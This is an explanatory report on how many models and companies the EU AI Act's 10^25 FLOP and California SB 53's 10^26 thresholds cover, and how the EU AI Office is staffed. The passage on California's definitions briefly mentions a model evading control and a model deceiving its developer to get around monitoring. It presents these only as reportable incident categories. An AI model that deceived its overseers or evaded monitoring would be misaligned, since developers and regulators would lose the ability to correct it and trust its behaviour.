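# How many models and developers the EU and California frontier AI thresholds cover, and how many staff regulators have to oversee them

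## What the two laws count and what they ask of regulators

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) put special duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Both laws identify those models mainly by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train them. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26.

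The EU's supervisor is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. California divides the work between the Attorney General and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally handles disasters.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Its training compute, by contrast, is something a developer has to plan for, because it must reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell companies to estimate the figure before the main training run starts, and offer two ways of doing so. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, by their peak speed, and by the share of that speed they actually reach. The other works from the design of the model. For many large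 language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The Commission's own worked example has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far below either threshold. By the same formula a model with 100 billion parameters would pass 10^25 at around 17 trillion tokens.

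Companies' training compute figures are estimates, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be above or below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The two laws also specify which compute counts. The EU total includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and for generating artificial training data that is not public. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one. SB 53's shorter rule counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

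Compute is a rough guide to ability, and the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy", but it keeps the covered group small. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, described the threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models. It put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros and noted that "a handful of companies" were then making them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with a similar aim, to follow the frontier without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Neither document specifies how many models or companies a regulator could manage. The caseload is small because compute is expensive, and it will stay small only if few companies can pay for it or the thresholds rise.

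### The EU rule

The AI Act's wider category is the general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Office supervises all of these models, so its work extends beyond the systemic-risk models, which face stricter duties.

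The European Commission's *Article 51* page, in its July 2026 text, lists two ways a model can enter the stricter class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The second is designation by the Commission, which may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it considers factors such as test results and the number of users.

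Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold, which dates from 2023, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as "currently under review".

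According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider (the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Providers estimate compute before training, so they can notify the Commission months before the model exists. The notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

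A provider can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as a rebuttal, because in the European Commission's reading a model that needs them still poses the risk. A rebuttal takes the AI Office much more work than an ordinary notification. Before rejecting an argument, the office must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. It must give written reasons whichever way it decides. If it accepts the argument, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

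The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to notify the Commission. Providers of models designated for equivalent capabilities or impact may ask for a reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information.

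Once a model is in the class, its provider must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Open-source models in the class are not exempt, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to comply. Those that have not must show the AI Office that they comply in another adequate way, and they may receive more requests for information, according to the guidelines.

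The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the provider of a large model released in 2024 has eight months left, so any count of models under enforceable duties depends on whether it includes such older models. A 2026 amending law postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026) but did not change these dates.

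### The California rule

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. At this tier the report is brief and covers the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the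 police, within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must follow it and review it every year. Their transparency reports must summarize the risk assessments for the model and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

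California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Most kinds of critical safety incident count only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has come true. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Because these definitions are narrow, developers may send Cal OES few reports even in a year with many smaller failures.

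The California thresholds are harder to change than the EU one. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions directly.

### Tasks, powers and penalties

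The table below sets out the regulators' work under each law. The EU column draws on the articles above and the European Commission's description of its enforcement powers. The California column draws on the text of SB 53.

| Task | AI Office (AI Act) | Cal OES and Attorney General (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who is covered | Read notifications, decide on rebuttals, designate models, keep the public list | No notification and no register |
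| Read safety documents | Technical documentation on request; providers' reports on risks and safeguards | Published frameworks and transparency reports; confidential summaries of internal-use risk, sent to Cal OES |
| Receive incident reports | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents; Cal OES must review those from developers and may review those from the public |
| Hear from insiders and customers | Whistleblowers, and companies that build on a model | Developers' safety staff, who may report to the Attorney General |
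| Request information | Yes | No power in SB 53 |
| Evaluate models | Yes, with access to the model | No power in SB 53 |
| Order changes | Yes, up to withdrawing a model from the market | No power in SB 53 |
| Punish | The Commission imposes fines | The Attorney General sues for civil penalties |
| Report to others | Publish the list of systemic-risk models | Yearly anonymized reports to the Legislature and Governor, from 2027 |

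Some of this work is too open-ended to show in a table. The AI Office starts with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and uses its formal powers only when those are not enough. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In California, SB 53 does not assign anyone to read the published frameworks. But a large developer breaks the law if it publishes a deficient framework or fails to follow its own, and the Attorney General can hardly establish either without people who understand the framework. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have had independent auditors do part of this checking every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 does not require such audits.

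The two laws' maximum penalties are far apart. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it withholds information, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order. The 3 percent limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and for a company with €20 billion it comes to €600 million.

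In California, the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The statute applies this penalty only to large frontier developers, although summaries of the law, including the Future of Privacy Forum's and the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), tend to present it as applying to all frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report is breaking the law but is not subject to this penalty.

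### Counting models and counting companies

The EU rule classifies models and the California rule classifies companies, so the two totals are not comparable as they stand.

Suppose a company called Northlight has $5 billion in annual revenue. It has trained five models from scratch, each with more than 10^26 FLOP, and sells them all in Europe. Under the AI Act, all five models count. Northlight must send the Commission five notifications and assess each model's risks for as long as that model is in use. Under SB 53, Northlight counts once, as a company. It publishes one framework and sends Cal OES one series of internal-use summaries. But it also owes a transparency report for each model it releases, so part of California's reading grows with the number of models.

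The EU figure also depends on what counts as a separate model, so product names are a poor guide to it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities, and anything the same provider later makes from that run counts as the same model. If Northlight's five products came from only two such runs, the EU count would fall from five to two. California's count would stay at one, but Northlight might still have to publish five transparency reports, because SB 53 requires one for each substantially modified version.

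A company can also enter the EU count by modifying another developer's model. The Commission treats it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company whose only model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train counts under the EU threshold but not California's.

The two counts can also fall in different ways. The AI Act's duties last for a model's lifecycle, and the Commission can raise the threshold. SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no end date, so a company that crosses 10^26 operations once remains a frontier developer until the Legislature changes the definition. Without a change in the law, companies can leave only the upper tier, which depends on the previous year's revenue.

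## Models above the EU threshold: official notifications and independent counts

Every provider of a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission, so the Commission should know better than anyone how many such models there are. But as of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the list that Article 52(6) requires or said how many notifications it has received.

The best substitute comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the compute used to train AI models. In mid-2025 it identified 33 models from 12 developers that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. That count is about a year and a half old, and the AI Act's rules would group and filter the models differently.

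### What the Commission has disclosed

In its guidelines, the European Commission told providers to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025 if they had trained, were training or were planning a systemic-risk model for release after that date. Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to decide on rebuttals and designate models as posing systemic risk.

The AI Office seems to have its own working list of companies that provide systemic-risk models. When it sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it asked those providers extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler. To do that, it almost certainly had to decide first which companies belonged in that group.

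Its public statements are much vaguer. The most specific remark in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* is that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since 2025. The Commission's announcement on the start of enforcement in August 2026 gives no number of models either. It mentions a list of more than 180 organisations, but they signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

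Even the AI Office's internal figure may be incomplete. In March 2026 an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training data summary that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The remark was not specifically about notifications, but the Commission could not fine anyone for failing to notify until August 2026.

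Confidentiality only partly explains the European Commission's silence. The Commission may keep confidential business information off the list, and it has good reason to withhold some of what notifications contain. For example, they include a compute estimate to two significant figures, which many developers do not publish, and they can reveal a model that the company has not announced.

Competitors would learn little from a list of models already on sale, beyond the fact that each model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. They would learn even less from the total number of notifications. The confidentiality clause limits what the list can contain, but the Commission must still publish one. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for doing so, so the Commission has not missed one.

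### Epoch AI's count of 33 models

Epoch first reviewed recent releases from the companies with enough hardware to train models on this scale, such as Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find lesser-known developers, it then searched public leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to be above the threshold. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

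The table below groups the 33 models by developer. The last column gives the highest compute estimate for any of each developer's models, but several newer OpenAI and Google models have no estimate.

| Developer | Country | Models | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
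| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

American companies account for 26 of the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone for 19.

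When a developer discloses a model's size and training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran, Epoch can calculate the compute much as the Commission tells providers to. It rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For the others, it uses whatever evidence is available. For Mistral Large, it combined the known cost of training with a cloud company's prices for renting chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied almost entirely on comments from Anthropic that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

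For some language models, test scores are the only useful evidence of their compute. For each test, Epoch fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that would match the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed, and takes the median across tests. Newer models need less compute to reach the same score, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

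Epoch tested this method by hiding the true compute of models it knew about and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can easily misclassify a model near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though it hardly matters for a model at 10^26. The method placed two models above the threshold whose true values were just below it. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. These two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the count may include some models that are just below the threshold.

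Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This extra computation raises their test scores, so Epoch could not infer training compute from those scores. Three others generate video, a field without standard tests. Epoch included these three because they produced better results than Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because their developers had more chips.

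The total could be too low or too high. Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. If all of them were above it, the total would be 55. Inflection may not belong in the count. It reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and the Act's presumption applies only above that figure. It reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute for Inflection-2.5, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch rounded this up to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 performed better than Inflection-2.

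The count is also out of date: it omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere calls the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There does not seem to be an equally careful count for late 2026. The main Epoch AI database is the obvious source for one. It tracks more than 3,600 models and usually adds major ones within two weeks of release, but its least certain estimates may be off by a factor of 30. A model listed at 10^26 FLOP could therefore be at 3.3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold.

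The worldwide total is now almost certainly higher than 33. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that "tens of models" were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

### When several releases are one model

Epoch does not count fine-tuned variants separately, so the many versions of Llama 3.1 405B appear as one entry. The Commission goes further and counts everything a provider makes from one large pre-training run as a single model. The one-third test for modifications applies only to other companies, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A provider could therefore spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on the original run and still have one model.

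But that later compute does count towards the threshold. If a model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and its provider later adds 3 × 10^24 of fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. So the Commission tells providers whose models start below the threshold to keep tracking their compute for as long as the model exists.

The rule is harder to apply to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The European Commission cites distillation as one reason it is hard to say what counts as a single model. If the small model is treated as part of the larger one, it adds nothing to the count. If it is treated as separate, its provider can leave out the larger model's compute, and the small model may then fall below 10^25 FLOP.

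OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show how much the total can vary. Epoch AI lists them as three models. It puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but it doesn't say which one. The Commission would count all three as one model if o1 and o3 were built on GPT-4o, but as three if o1 and o3 each had their own pre-training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are likely below the threshold.

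| Way of counting the same releases | Total |
|---|---|
| Every product name, including the mini versions | 6 |
| Epoch's table | 3 |
| Commission's rule, if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had separate pre-training runs | 3 |
| Commission's rule, if all three came from one run | 1 |
| Models whose duties the Commission can enforce in December 2026 | 0 |

The last row is zero because all these products were on sale before 2 August 2025, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to make them comply.

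Applying the Commission's rule to all 33 models would leave at least 12, one for each developer. The true figure must be higher. Grok-3, for example, took about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2, so the two almost certainly came from different training runs.

These rules could still change, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has also issued newer guidance on general-purpose models, covered in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

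### When a modified model adds to the count

A company that modifies another developer's model adds to the count only if it passes the one-third test, which takes a lot of compute for the largest models. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold for a model trained from scratch.

If the modifying company does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the European Commission applies a lower bar of a third of the threshold itself, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a company passes the bar when modifying a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be a systemic-risk model too, and the company must notify the Commission.

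Many business customers fine-tune a model through its developer's online service and never hold a copy. These cases may not add to the count, because the Commission considers who controls a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) when deciding who has modified it. In these cases, the original developer would normally control them. In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would pass the one-third test, but it expected the number to grow as companies use more compute to modify models.

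### Models outside the EU market, older models and internal models

Epoch's count is worldwide, while the AI Act covers only models that reach the EU market. A model reaches that market if Europeans can download it or use it through a cloud service or chatbot.

A model can also reach the EU inside another company's product. If a Chinese developer supplies a model to a Singapore firm that builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU, the model is on the EU market and the Chinese developer is its provider. If the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Singapore firm would be the provider instead, but the number of models would be the same. Epoch's table does not show where each model was available, so some of its five Chinese and Saudi models may fall outside the AI Act.

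The grace period for older models has a larger effect on what the Commission can enforce today. Epoch compiled its table in mid-2025, so nearly all of the 33 models that reached the EU market must have done so early enough to qualify for the grace period. One possible exception is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch listed it. Most of the models for which the Commission can already enforce duties therefore came out after Epoch's count.

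The grace period covers a model's whole lifecycle, and later versions count as the same model. An upgrade released in 2026 therefore seems to keep the 2027 deadline if it came from an older pre-training run. Some notifications for older models may also arrive only shortly before that deadline.

Epoch also keeps obsolete models in its table, such as GPT-4 from 2023. Under the AI Act, a provider's duties should end once a model is no longer available or in use, so the official total can fall as companies retire old models.

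Models that companies use only internally are the hardest to count. The Commission considers such a model to be on the market if the company uses it for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Paris would probably qualify. A model that only helps researchers plan experiments probably would not, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Many other cases are open to argument, such as whether an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's chatbot is essential to the product or merely useful.

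Epoch counts only publicly disclosed models, so it misses internal ones. The Commission should know about more of them, because notifications also cover models that companies have not yet released.

### How many companies are providers

The number of companies is easier to estimate, since it does not depend on how many releases count as one model. Epoch's table lists 12 developers for mid-2025. Four of them, Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco, count only if their models reach the EU market, and a fifth, Inflection, may not have crossed the threshold. Without these five, there are seven: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Mistral. A reasonable range for mid-2025 is therefore seven to 12, though some of the 22 uncertain models could add other developers, such as Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling.

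The European Commission's descriptions are consistent with a number of this size. In March 2025, the Commission wrote of "a handful of companies". Its *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

The list of companies that signed that chapter is a poor guide to the total, because providers without a systemic-risk model may also sign it and some companies with such models did not sign. Bertuzzi (August 2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reported that most leading Western developers had signed the Code but that Meta, which has two models in Epoch's table, had not.

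A fair working estimate for December 2026 is about a dozen providers with models above the EU threshold. The actual number is more likely to be higher than lower, because the threshold has stayed the same while training runs have grown.

The table below brings these counts together. The figures of 12 and seven developers are tallies from Epoch's list of models.

| Count | What it covers | Date | Source |
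|---|---|---|---|
| No public figure | Models on the Article 52(6) list | December 2026 | European Commission |
| No public figure | Notifications received | December 2026 | European Commission |
| 33 | Publicly disclosed models worldwide with at least 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| 9 | Models among the 33 with a high-precision estimate | Mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| 22 | Further models that might be above the threshold | Mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
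| "Tens" | Models expected to pass the threshold in the following months | April 2026 | Bertuzzi |
| 12 | Developers of the 33 models | Mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| 7 | US and European developers among the 12, without Inflection | Mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| "A handful" | Companies then training models above the threshold | March 2025 | European Commission |
| "Small number" | Providers with duties under the Code's safety and security chapter | Undated | European Commission |

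## The EU AI Office: staff, budget and hiring

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, about half of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act. About 40 are in the AI Safety unit, which handles systemic-risk models. The office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, so it hires under the Commission's staff rules and depends on the EU's yearly budget.

### Three headcounts

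The figure for the whole office comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a Polish member of the European Parliament, Piotr Müller, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen's written reply, which Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quoted around June 2026, put the office at more than 140 staff and its AI Safety unit at over 40. (The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gave an older figure, "more than 125", in May.)

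Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has just over 40 people, so "most" could mean as few as 21, and not all of those will be able to test a frontier model. The unit also needs non-technical staff, such as the administrative agent the European Commission (2025) advertised for in August 2025.

Other counts of the safety unit are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a count of 36 in late July 2026. The New York Times reported about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Departures or different ways of counting temporary or administrative staff could explain the difference.

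The third headcount covers the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, which together had 71 people in July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If 36 to 40 of them were in AI Safety, the other 31 to 35 were in Regulation and Compliance.

That leaves about 70 people in the rest of the office, which mostly promotes AI. According to EUbusiness, one unit funds research and robotics, another works on public uses of AI such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and a third tracks investment and encourages companies to adopt AI. A fourth covers health and life science.

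The safety unit's headcount is the best single measure of the office's capacity to oversee systemic-risk models. According to Eunews (2024), the Commission's plan for the office gave that unit the job of identifying systemic risks, finding ways to reduce them and working out how to test models. A case against a provider also needs lawyers, most of whom would come from Regulation and Compliance. That unit also works on the rest of the AI Act, from banned uses of AI to labels on deepfakes, so the 71 people are an upper limit on the enforcement staff available for systemic-risk models, and the 140 figure is a poor measure of that staff.

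### Growth since 2024

The original plan was for 140 employees. About 60 already worked for the Commission, and the office hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*. Some early reports, such as the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), mistook the planned total for the number of staff on the office's first day, 16 June 2024.

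Six months later, the office had only about 85 staff, and about 30 of them worked on the AI Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, complained that the Commission had promised in December 2023 to add 80 people to implement it but seemed to be spreading them across the whole office.

The office's first hiring round opened on 7 March 2024, for technology specialists and administrative assistants, according to era.gv.at's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). That round and another in July produced 27 technology specialists, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In December 2024 the European Commission began looking for legal and policy officers for all five of the office's units at the time.

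By May 2025 the office had 100 staff and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year, according to Euronews (2025). Around September, Transformer reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by December, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen gave her figure of "more than 140" roughly six months after December, so the office probably missed the target of 160.

| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the AI Act | Source |
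|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | Not given | Euronews |
| About September 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| About June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI Safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 in AI Safety | Stan |
| July 2026 | Not given | 71 in AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance | Politis |
| September 2026 | Not given | About 40 in AI Safety | Uuk |

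Most of the office's growth seems to have gone to enforcement. Between December 2024 and mid-2026, the office gained about 55 people, while the number working on the AI Act rose by about 40. The comparison is rough because Voss counted people by task and Politis by unit. In July 2026, the two enforcement units had fewer people than the 80 *additional* staff that Voss said the Commission had promised. Voss had wanted the units to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025.

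Two of the most important posts stayed empty for much of this time. The AI Safety unit had no permanent head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on digital policy for two decades. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office still had no lead scientific adviser then, a year after applications had closed. By July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, to the post.

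The second vacancy may have slowed other hiring. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the adviser would strongly influence recruitment and that the office would struggle to attract technical staff without a well-qualified one. The safety unit's early technical hires did include Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller from Google. But at least two people left the AI Office for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, according to Transformer.

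### Why hiring has been slow

Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found that the office's job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at very low rates. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and the Commission's fixed pay scales make it hard for the office to compete.

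Recruitment also takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited.

The Commission also recruits from a small pool. Its staff normally have to be EU citizens. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought there was also an unwritten political preference for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few AI experts have a European nationality, and that many who do move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

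The citizenship rule has exceptions, but using them can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and others. The Commission later said it would prefer a European as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Euronews.

Contract terms may also put off some candidates. The latest recruitment call, in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), offers one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to six years in total. Someone who starts in 2027 would have to leave the post by 2033, when they would know the companies and their models well. Candidates must also speak two EU languages and pass a standard EU selection test, although they can apply before taking it.

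The Commission has mostly responded to criticism by pointing to its existing staff and planning more posts. In her reply to Müller, Virkkunen stressed the safety unit's technical expertise. She also mentioned support from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the powers the office would gain in August 2026 to demand information and access to models. With those powers, the office no longer depends on companies' goodwill, but its staff have more to analyse as it obtains more information.

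The 2026 call widens the search. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in AI security, computer hardware and forecasting, and does not require them to have regulatory experience, though it counts as an advantage. The citizenship rule still applies.

### Work beyond systemic-risk models

The enforcement units also supervise all the other general-purpose models. According to Transformer, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice by mid-September 2025. This is a rough indication of the total number of providers, and it is more than twice the estimated number with models above the threshold, which is about a dozen. Even for smaller models, the office has to check that providers have a copyright policy and have published a summary of their training data.

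Under the 2026 call, the same legal officers may work on investigations and on writing guidelines, codes of practice, technical standards and secondary legislation. The office also represents the Commission in international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), though other units and a separate adviser on international affairs do some of this work.

In 2026 lawmakers gave the office another large task: supervising some AI *systems*, the finished products in which models run. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on the change in May. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June.

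The office is now responsible for AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and for those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, the EU Digital Services Act's category for services with huge numbers of users. National authorities keep control in some areas, including law enforcement, border management, courts and finance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

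ChatGPT fits both descriptions because OpenAI makes the chatbot and the models behind it, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as Uuk notes. The AI Office therefore has to check the models against one set of duties and the chatbot against another. Some of the work overlaps, and the Commission expected its model evaluations to help it assess systems. But checking whether ChatGPT labels its images properly has little to do with checking whether the model behind it could help someone make a weapon.

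The Council of the EU has published the Commission's November 2025 proposal for these changes, together with a financial statement that describes the extra work. The office may have to:

- examine documents, training data and, where necessary, the source code of high-risk systems
- supervise tests in real-world conditions
- handle complaints and serious incidents
- impose penalties
- run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision, from 2028.

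The proposal also made the Commission responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Commission could delegate these checks to outside testing bodies, with the companies paying the fees, so the checks could take less staff time than its other duties.

The office has taken on some of its new duties before the arrival of the staff it plans to recruit in 2027. Transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content took effect in August 2026, and existing systems had until 2 December to comply with the labelling rules. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent began the same day. Most rules for high-risk systems will follow in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Politis.

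### New posts and the money for them

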